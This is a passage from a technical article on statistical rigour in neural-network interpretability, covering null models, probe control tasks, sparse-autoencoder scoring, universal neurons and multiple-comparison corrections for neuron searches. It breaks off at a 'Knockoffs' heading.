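Some null models are useless for some analyses. A linear probe that reads a whole layer scores the same after a rotation, because its weights can rotate too. Rotation is informative only when the analysis treats neurons one at a time. Reinitialising a block can also leave a probe's score almost unchanged, because the block adds its output to the hidden state and the information already there mostly survives. That result indicates that the information came from earlier layers.

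### From null scores to a p-value

The formal test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies one analysis to the real network and to $B$ null models. If $T$ is the real score and $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$, the Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe on a trained network has an accuracy of 0.74. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on 100 random networks. Their accuracies average 0.68, and three reach 0.74 or more, so $\hat{p} = 4/101 = 0.04$. The result is significant at the 5% level, but the probe is only 6 points better than a typical random network, compared with 24 points better than guessing. The analyst can credit only those 6 points to training.

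The test is valid for any number $B$ of null models, but the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$. This minimum is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. A search over thousands of neurons requires far smaller p-values, so it needs either many more null models or a different correction for multiple comparisons.

Every step of the analysis, including the selection of neurons, has to run on every null model. If the analyst reports the best of 4,096 neurons in the trained network, the null score is the best of 4,096 in each random network rather than the score of a typical neuron. The paper's claim that full randomisation leaves no dead-salmon artifacts is slightly too strong, because at a cut-off of 0.05, a random network compared with other random networks will still pass up to 5% of the time.

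### Probes on random networks

The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks. In the first, the experimenters trained linear probes for sentiment on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 IMDb sentences, and compared them with probes on 100 random reinitialisations of the model. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained model's lead over those networks was larger in the later layers.

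A random network can reach this accuracy because it still gives each word its own vector. Averaging these vectors over a sentence preserves information about how often each word appears. The word "terrible" always pushes the average in the same direction, and the probe can learn that direction from the labels. This probe's accuracy, on this much data, is therefore poor evidence that BERT computes sentiment, though the experiment doesn't show that BERT ignores it.

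In the second task, the probes predicted parts of speech for individual words in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers significantly outperformed the random networks. A word's identity alone partly predicts its part of speech, so the probes on random networks could do better than chance here too.

The third task shows how much the choice of null model matters. The probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from hidden states of the small language model Pythia-160M. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised only the blocks above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% at the last layer, after the random blocks. The trained model's final layers beat the 38% baseline by about 25 standard deviations, but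 a model that copied its embeddings forward unchanged would also beat it. To show that the later layers improve the model's map of places, the analyst has to compare them with the embeddings.

### Labels that a probe has to memorise

Random networks test whether training matters, but not how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a null model for this, called a control task, which keeps the network and changes the labels. Each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. The probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

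They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The more complex probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech but could memorise far more. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

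Selectivity can also differ between networks whose probes are about equally accurate. The next table compares linear probes on ELMo's two layers with a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings.

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
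| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network. But word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the probe there has to rely more on something else that predicts the part of speech. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the network must have acquired this property in training.

The table also shows a weakness of the method. Control accuracy varies by 10 points among the three linear probes, so it can't depend on the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe had an accuracy of 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation can contain the relevant information even when the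 labels are random. The labels depend on word identity, which the representation encodes, so a high control score can reflect the representation as well as the probe.

Control labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut the analyst is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state would succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, to measure what the probe read beyond position. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

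When the probe predicts a number, the analyst can compare errors instead of accuracy. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values ten times, averaged the errors, and reported one minus the ratio of the real error to this average. For example, a real error of 300 km and a shuffled average of 1,200 km give a score of 0.75, while a real error equal to the shuffled average gives 0.

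Control tasks matter little for a single neuron with a threshold, because it has almost no capacity to memorise. They become important when the analyst picks the best few neurons out of thousands, because that selection can fit arbitrary labels.

### Descriptions of units in random networks

Automatic descriptions need a null model as much as probes do. The main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, wide networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activations with only a few of their own units active at a time. Researchers call these units latents and hope each represents a single concept. To score a latent, they prompt a language model to describe the inputs that activate it. They then prompt a language model to use that description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a set of examples. The score is the AUROC of these judgements.

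Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model's weights before its first training step
- normally distributed noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
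- the same noise, but with the trained embeddings left in place

In another control, each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

The reason is similar to that for the sentiment probes. Many latents in random networks respond to only one token, which makes them easy to describe. For example, one latent in a fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in the town of Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. Heap and colleagues used a different statistic to separate the trained and random models, the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose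 with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

Other results are more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, though the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, needn't be rare or tied to a single token. Because the scores may not separate trained from random networks in a given setting, the analyst has to check. Heap and colleagues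 studied only one family of models, scored 100 latents per autoencoder, and don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

How the weights are randomised also matters. Noise that matched the scale of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the original starting weights did. Comparing a model only with its untrained starting point may therefore set a baseline that is too easy to beat.

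### Neurons that recur across models

The random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues used as a null model in 2024 address a different question, whether the match between neurons in separately trained models is better than the match between arbitrary directions. To build the mixtures, they multiplied the activations of each layer by a matrix of random normal numbers, which is approximately a rotation. A neuron's excess correlation, measured over 100 million tokens against four other models, is

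$$\text{excess} = \frac{(r_1 - b_1) + (r_2 - b_2) + (r_3 - b_3) + (r_4 - b_4)}{4}$$

where $r_k$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the $k$-th model and $b_k$ its highest correlation with any of that model's random mixtures. If a neuron's best matches in the four models are 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.71, and its best mixtures reach 0.24, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.19, the excess is 0.76 − 0.21 = 0.55.

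Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, which was true of 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in GPT-2 medium. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but about 4% in GPT-2 small. Because the cut-off is arbitrary, these shares are only comparable with others that use the same one. The matches were fairly consistent across the four models compared, as the correlations with the best- and worst-matching models differed by an average of 0.05 for all neurons and 0.11 for the universal ones.

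The universal neurons had high skewness and kurtosis because their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive. To find out what the neurons responded to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of a neuron's variance each test explained. The most common type of neuron responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to a letter of the alphabet, a comma just before the current token, a position in the text, or topics such as medicine. These explanations don't depend on the mixtures, so they are separate evidence that many of the matches are meaningful.

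### Are random mixtures a fair baseline for rare neurons?

A mixture of thousands of neurons is much closer to normal than the neurons in it. Suppose all 4,096 neurons in a layer are independent, have equal variance and are active on 1% of tokens, at a constant value. Each neuron has a kurtosis of 98, but a mixture with random normal weights has a kurtosis of only about 3.07. Real mixtures will be less normal than this because real neurons are correlated and a few have much larger variance than the rest. They will still be more normal than a neuron that is rarely active.

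The difference in shape limits the baseline. If a neuron is on for a share $p$ of tokens and off for the rest, its correlation with a normally distributed variable can never exceed

$$\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The limit is 0.27 for a neuron active on 1% of tokens and 0.11 for one active on 0.1%. Even a mixture whose highest values fell on exactly the right tokens would get no further. Another rare neuron can reach 1. A neuron with normally distributed activations faces no such limit, because a mixture could in principle match it perfectly.

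Whether this baseline is unfair depends on the claim. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the mixtures to represent a layer in which individual neurons have no special status. The baseline is fair for this purpose because neurons in such a layer would look like the mixtures, so the real neurons' different shape is part of what the comparison should detect.

A low baseline is too easy to beat if the claim is that two neurons respond to the same concept. Suppose one neuron is active on Spanish text, which makes up 1% of the tokens, and another on all text in Romance languages, which makes up 2%. Their correlation is 0.70, which exceeds a baseline of 0.15 by 0.55, so the Spanish neuron counts as having a match even though the two neurons respond to different things. The low baseline makes a partial overlap look like a close match. Chance doesn't explain the correlation, since two unrelated neurons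 would have a correlation of roughly 0.0001 over 100 million independent tokens.

The easier baseline may also explain some of the association between universality and kurtosis, though probably not all of it. The best mixture almost always has a positive correlation, so a neuron with an excess above 0.5 must have real matches that average above 0.5. The baseline can therefore exclude only neurons that already have good matches. It is unknown how many nearly normal neurons had good matches but failed because their baselines were higher.

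An analyst can test whether the difference in shape explains the excess by giving each mixture the same distribution of values as the neuron. This means replacing the mixture's largest value with the neuron's largest, its second largest with the neuron's second largest, and so on, before calculating the correlation. A mixture that picks out exactly the right 1% of tokens then has a correlation of 1 instead of 0.27. If the excess stays above 0.5 against these reshaped mixtures, the difference in shape doesn't explain it. A simpler check is to report the real and baseline correlations separately for neurons with low, medium and high kurtosis.

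### Earlier checkpoints and random neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracks the same measure through training, using 5 million tokens of text and five GPT-2 small models, each saved at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The table gives the percentage of universal neurons at three cut-offs for the excess correlation.

| Cut-off | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
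|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The share of universal neurons falls by almost 80% when the cut-off rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but it grows over training at every cut-off, so the trend is more trustworthy than any one figure. Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint, and over 80% of them were still universal at later ones. None of these checkpoints is a strict null model, because all of them already had universal neurons. Testing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the matching between neurons comes from the architecture and the text. The percentages are also not directly comparable with the 4% that Gurnee and colleagues found, because the follow-up compared two models at a time and the original study averaged over four.

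Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed them very little. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need its own check. The natural comparison is to zero a random set of the same size from the same layers, but they don't report this. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and zeroing a neuron with larger output weights changes the hidden state more, whatever the neuron represents. The random neurons should therefore also match the universal ones in weight size and in how often they are active.

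The same problem affects a smaller experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They found a neuron in GPT-2 medium's last layer with very large weights and almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Raising its activation made the model less certain by changing how the final normalisation step scales the hidden state. They compared this neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, but excluded the 10% with the largest weights. The controls therefore differed from the neuron in weight size as well as in their direct effect on predictions. Including neurons with equally large weights and an ordinary direct effect would have shown whether large weights alone were enough to make the model less certain.

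### Errors that a null model can't detect

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error is variation due to the sample, the random seed or the settings, and includes errors from running multiple tests without correction. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when someone uses a linear probe to find something the network encodes nonlinearly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, such as citing a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The random BERT example combines estimation error with this mismatch. Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch.

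Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. Its smallest example is a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. With B fixed at 0, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and with A fixed at 0, so does B. Both explanations would easily beat a random network, and since the units are interchangeable, neither explanation is simpler. Intervening on one unit at a time can distinguish them. If the input is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict.

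The paper also uses this example to answer those who would choose among explanations by their simplicity. It replies to those who expect better methods to solve the problems that most of the improvements so far, such as restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Others hold that a network really does implement one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't dispute this, but points out that the evidence still has to single that algorithm out. It accepts treating explanations as descriptive statistics for claims about correlations, but not for claims about what a component does, which need interventions. Some engineers judge an explanation by its usefulness, and the paper replies that a benchmark of usefulness can produce dead salmons too if it has no null model.

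The paper exempts studies of what human users understand and exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. The second exemption is easy to abuse, because a neuron found while exploring is often later reported as a result. The analyst should test any such neuron against a null model on data not used to find it.

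## Setting a threshold when thousands of neurons are tested

The score a neuron needs to beat a null model depends on how many neurons the analyst searched. Suppose an analyst is looking for neurons that respond to French in a model with 348,160 MLP neurons. Each neuron's score is the difference between its mean activation on French text and its mean activation on other text, divided by the standard deviation this difference would have if the neuron had nothing to do with French. The analyst reports every neuron that scores above 4.

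If no neuron is related to French and the scores are normally distributed, 0.0032% of neurons, or about 11, will score above 4. If the scores instead follow the rescaled Student t distribution from the earlier example, with 10 degrees of freedom, about 208 will. The analyst would have to raise the cut-off to about 5.9 to reduce that number to 11. Eleven false findings may be tolerable in a list of 2,000 neurons but not in a list of 15, so the cut-off also depends on which kind of error the analyst wants to limit.

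### What common cut-offs control

Many published cut-offs do not control an error rate. *Network Dissection* (2017), which matched units in image classifiers to visual concepts, counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values across all locations in all images. It called the unit a detector for a concept if the intersection over union of the active area and the concept's labelled area exceeded 0.04. These cut-offs fix how often each unit is active and set a minimum overlap, but they do not limit the number of false detectors.

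*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. However, it is well above the average overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.005 at most for a unit active at 0.5% of locations. A bigger problem is that such a unit can never reach 0.04 for a concept covering more than 12.5% of the scored locations, however well it tracks the concept, because 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The cut-off is therefore usable for comparing networks, but not for estimating how many of the detectors are real.

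Researchers looking for language-specific neurons usually select a fixed percentage of neurons. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron's activation was positive. They divided these shares by their sum and calculated the entropy, which is low when one or two languages dominate. For example, a neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 1.23, compared with 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all seven. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

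This rule would select about 3,482 neurons in the example model even if none were specific to a language. Entropy also doesn't depend on the overall level of activity, so a neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of tokens in the other languages would score 1.23 too. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. This percentile was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used a threshold of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the same rule requires different levels of activity in different models.

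Tang and colleagues showed that their selected neurons matter as a group. When they switched off the French neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, GPT-4's rating of the model's French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 out of 10. The rating was 4.22 when they switched off random neurons instead. But the rating for Spanish also fell, from 3.51 to 2.29, and switching off the whole group at once can't show how many of its 6,082 neurons belong there. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the selection rule counts neurons as language-specific even when several languages share them.

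Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the selection also depends on which languages the analyst includes. They replaced the cut-off at zero with the 90th percentile of activations and got a largely different set of neurons. Read literally, their formula compares a neuron's activations in one language with the 90th percentile of those same activations, so 10% would exceed the cut-off for every neuron. Their description in words refers to the overall distribution, which would avoid this problem. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also selects a percentage of neurons, but found that the damage from its interventions became steadily less specific to the target language as the percentage grew. This supports its ranking of neurons but doesn't show how many to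 select.

A significance test wouldn't settle where to set the threshold either. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language. If tokens were independent, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in activity would be at least 14 standard errors, so almost every neuron would differ significantly between languages. A minimum effect size is reasonable here, but it has to be high. *DPN-LE* (2026), a search for personality neurons, measures effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two class means divided by the standard deviation within classes. For openness, it reports that 40.5% of the 14,336 neurons in one LLaMA layer had a d above 0.8, and 30.4% had a d above 1.

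Testing a cut-off on a few null examples gives only a loose limit on its error rate. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) associated a sparse-autoencoder feature with a token if that token came next more than four times as often when the feature was active as overall. None of its 16 artificial features passed. But even if these count as independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the pass rate is 17%, which would be about 59,000 neurons in the example model. The paper's ablation tests supported a concept-specific effect for 45% of the 405 selected features tested and 0.5% of the controls with similar activity. The cut-off was informative, but more than half of the selected features lacked this support.

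### Cut-offs in standard deviations

A cut-off in standard deviations fixes an error rate for each neuron if the null distribution is right. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked for neurons that medical language models rely on to answer exam questions. They made all of a neuron's output weights equal in size, kept their signs, and measured the fall in the score margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. A neuron passed if its effect was more than 2 standard deviations above the mean for random neurons.

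A normal distribution has 2.3% of its values above that point, so the cut-off would produce about 7,900 false findings in the example model. Shreyas and colleagues applied it to only 451 to 512 candidates in each fine-tuned model, which they had chosen using separate data. They therefore expected at most about 12 false findings per model, or 18% to 27% of the neurons that passed.

This calculation assumes that random neurons are a fair comparison for the candidates. The candidates had a large predicted effect, while the random neurons came from all layers and didn't match them in layer or weight size. If the effects of irrelevant candidates varied 1.5 times as much as those of random neurons, 9% would pass, or about 47 of 512, in a model where 64 passed. In the four models without medical training, 9, 12, 19 and 31 candidates passed. If these models had similar numbers of candidates, the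 two shortest lists are no longer than chance could produce. Shreyas and colleagues also describe these lists as weakly identified.

Some searches test each neuron at an ordinary significance threshold without correcting for the number of neurons tested. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) kept neurons whose activity differed between four parts of speech with p < 0.05 in a chi-squared test. It ran the test on neurons it had already selected for appearing often for one part of speech. If both steps used the same counts, the p-values are too small because the selection favours neurons with uneven counts.

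| Cut-off | What it fixes | Neurons passing out of 348,160 if all are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 for each neuron | False-alarm rate per neuron | 17,408 |
| More than 2 standard deviations | False-alarm rate per neuron, if scores are normal | 7,900 |
| More than 4 standard deviations | False-alarm rate per neuron, if scores are normal | 11, or 208 with the t distribution |
| Lowest 1% of entropy scores | Number of neurons selected | 3,482 |
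| Overlap above 0.04, or d above 0.8 | Minimum effect size | Unknown without a null model |

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of reporting even one false finding. The analyst divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests $m$ and reports only neurons whose p-values are at or below the result. With 348,160 neurons and a limit of 5%, a reported neuron's p-value must be at most 0.05/348,160, or 1.4 in 10 million. If the scores are normally distributed, the cut-off is 5.13 standard deviations.

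The correction does not fix a wrong null distribution. If the scores follow the t distribution, about 33 irrelevant neurons pass a cut-off of 5.13, and the analyst would need a cut-off of 10.75 to get the intended 5%. Correcting for more tests makes the error worse because it pushes the cut-off further into the tail.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

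$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

and reports the first $k$ neurons. Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value and $q$ is the target rate.

Shreyas and colleagues provide an example small enough to work by hand. In six medical models, they tested whether the neurons whose fine-tuned weights lowered the margin on a second benchmark were in deeper layers than the others. The p-values were 0.002, 0.011, 0.19, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.72. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, which only the first result meets. Under Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%, the limit for the second p-value is 2 × 0.05/6 = 0.0167, so the first two results are significant.

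In the French example, suppose the procedure selects 400 neurons at $q$ = 0.05. The limit is then 400 × 0.05/348,160 = 0.000057, or 3.86 standard deviations if scores are normal. In that case, about 20 irrelevant neurons would pass, or 5% of the 400. If the scores of irrelevant neurons follow the t distribution instead, about 267 would pass, so two-thirds of the selected neurons would be false discoveries, while the analyst would still report a false discovery rate of 5%.

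Even a correct list of associations may be a poor guide to which neurons or features affect the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini–Hochberg to select features associated with a model's answers. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the top-ranked of 39 features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this prompt afterwards as an illustration, but the broader results are consistent with it. Across four models, predictions from a linear fit to activations had the right sign for only 17% to 35% of the ablations that had an effect, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

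### Testing the highest score

A permutation test on the maximum score also limits the probability of any false finding, without assuming that the scores are normal. In the French example it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels "French" and "other" among the documents, using the same shuffle for every neuron.
2. Recalculate all 348,160 scores and record the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and keep all the maxima.
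4. Calculate each neuron's p-value with the Monte Carlo formula from the previous section, using the maxima as the null scores, and report the neuron if this adjusted p-value is at most 0.05.

The shuffled scores reproduce the heavy tails of the real data, so the cut-off automatically rises when the tails are heavier. As in any permutation test, the analyst has to keep related documents together when shuffling.

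The test also needs far fewer null draws than a separate p-value for each neuron. Twenty shuffles are enough for a single neuron, whose p-value can be as low as 1/21. But Bonferroni multiplies each p-value by the number of neurons, 348,160, and caps the result at 1, so after 20 shuffles every corrected p-value is 1. At least 6,963,199 shuffles are needed before any neuron can be significant. With 20 shuffles, Benjamini–Hochberg could report significant neurons only if at least 331,581 of them, 95% of the model, scored above all their shuffles.

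With the maximum statistic, every shuffle already includes the search over all neurons, so no further correction is needed. A neuron that scores above the maxima of all 20 shuffles has an adjusted p-value of 0.048 and counts as significant. Twenty shuffles are barely enough, though, because the highest of 20 maxima varies a lot. A cut-off set this way has a true error rate above 10% about one time in eight. With 999 shuffles, the true rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%.

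Two shortcuts for getting separate p-values from only 20 shuffles are unreliable. One is to pool the null scores of all neurons, which gives almost 7 million values and a smallest p-value just low enough for Bonferroni. Pooling is valid only if every neuron has the same null distribution. If a few neurons have much heavier tails than the rest, the pooled p-values are too small for them and too large for the others. The other shortcut is to estimate each neuron's null mean and standard deviation from its 20 null scores, then apply the cut-off of 4. Even if the scores are normally distributed, 20 values estimate the standard deviation so imprecisely that about 165 irrelevant neurons would pass instead of 11.

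The same limit applies to p-values from a bootstrap. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) used 1,000 resamples, so its smallest two-sided p-value was 2/1001, or about 0.002. That was small enough for its families of at most 24 comparisons, since a Bonferroni correction would allow up to 25 at this resolution.

If the claim is about a group of neurons, the analyst can test one summary statistic. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each of a range of tasks and measured how much the sets overlapped. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same cognitive domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. None of 10,000 random assignments of tasks to domains gave as large a difference. This is good evidence that related tasks share neurons,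 but it doesn't show that any particular neuron is specialised.

### What correlation between neurons does

Neurons in the same model are correlated, which affects each method differently. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 348,160 neurons form groups of 100 with identical scores. If the scores are normal, the expected number of false findings above 4 standard deviations is still 11. But about 90% of such searches would produce no false findings, and the rest would produce 100 or more. A list of 100 similar neurons may therefore result from a single chance event.

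Bonferroni remains valid under any correlation between neurons, but correlation makes it too strict. There are effectively only about 3,482 tests in this case, so a cut-off of 4.18 would be enough instead of 5.13. The permutation test finds the lower cut-off automatically if the analyst uses the same shuffle for all neurons. Shuffling each neuron separately would destroy the correlation that makes the lower cut-off possible. A few neurons whose scores have very heavy tails can still raise the cut-off for all neurons, so the analyst should first put each neuron's scores on a common scale.

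The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid for independent tests and for certain forms of positive correlation. For arbitrary dependence, the analyst can divide $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 13.3 for the example model. Even when the procedure is valid, it controls only the average share of false findings over repeated studies. If neurons are strongly correlated, the share in a single list can be much higher than $q$.

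### The search for grandmother cells in TabPFN

A correction can make one test useless and leave the conclusion dependent on another, as happened in a study of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds to only one concept. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* looked for them among the 192 hidden-state coordinates of each of TabPFN's 12 layers, 2,304 in all. The data were records of emergency patients, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. TabPFN predicted four outcomes from these records, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.88.

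For each neuron $i$ and concept $j$, the study estimated the mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's value reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. It calculated the share $p_{ij}$ of neurons with at least as much mutual information and defined two scores:

$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln p_{ij}, \qquad \text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_c \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

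The most informative neuron for a concept has the highest possible surprisal, $\ln 2304 = 7.74$. A selectivity of 1 would mean the neuron stands out for only one concept.

The null hypothesis is that no neuron prefers any concept. The study also assumed that mutual information is independent and identically distributed across neurons, and surprisal across concepts. Then $p_{ij}$ is approximately uniform between 0 and 1, surprisal is exponential with a mean of 1, and a selectivity of $s$ among $C$ concepts has the p-value $(1-s)^{C-1}$. With $N$ neurons, the combined p-value is

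$$p = \min\big(1,\; 2NC \cdot \min(p_{ij},\, (1-s)^{C-1})\big)$$

where $NC$ corrects for the number of neuron–concept pairs and the 2 for taking the better of two tests. For each task, the study rescaled both scores and reported the pair with the highest sum.

| Prediction task | Neuron and layer | Diagnosis | Surprisal | Selectivity | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
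| Hospitalisation | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are significant and would remain so after a further correction for four tasks. The study concluded that some neurons are moderately selective but that none is a grandmother cell. Its search also found higher-scoring pairs than two kinds of sparse probe did, as expected, because the probes weren't designed to find high surprisal and selectivity.

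The surprisal test could never have produced a significant result. The count of neurons with at least as much mutual information always includes the neuron itself, so $p_{ij}$ can't be lower than $1/N$. Multiplying by $2NC$ gives at least $2C$, which the formula caps at 1. In the last row, for example, the neuron was the most informative of all 2,304 about transport accidents, but its p-value was 1.00. The paper acknowledges that the ranking reduces statistical power and that selectivity effectively determines significance, but the ranking actually leaves the surprisal test with no power.

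The significant results therefore depend on the selectivity test. The paper lists 24 diagnostic codes at this level, but its p-values are more consistent with 16 to 20 concepts. With 20 concepts, a selectivity of 0.73 has a p-value of $0.27^{19} = 1.6 \times 10^{-11}$. Multiplying this by $2NC = 92{,}160$ gives 0.0000014, close to the published value.

Most of the evidence comes from the diagnoses that the neuron is not supposed to represent. Neuron 113 had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, which made it the fifth most informative of the 2304 neurons ($2304 \times e^{-6.13} = 5$). That surprisal is 0.73 of the neuron's total across all diagnoses, so the total is 8.4 and the other 19 diagnoses contribute only 2.3. Their average is 0.12, compared with 1 expected under the null hypothesis. A surprisal of 0.12 means that 89% of the neurons were at least as informative, so neuron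 113 ranked near the bottom for almost all the other diagnoses.

That would be extraordinary if the ranks were independent. But a neuron that carries little information would rank low for every common diagnosis. For a rare diagnosis, the estimated mutual information is mostly noise, so the same neuron could rank high by luck and appear very selective. Many of the most extreme pairs involved transport accidents, which would fit this explanation if that diagnosis was rare in the data. The paper acknowledges that its test ignores scarce data and dependence between layers and between diagnoses, but it doesn't measure their effect.

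To set a threshold for congenital malformations, the analyst could shuffle only the labels for that diagnosis and record the highest selectivity that any neuron then reaches. The other labels stay in place, so a neuron that is uninformative about them remains so. Repeating this for 20 diagnoses, with a Bonferroni correction across them, takes at least 399 shuffles per diagnosis.

### Knockoffs

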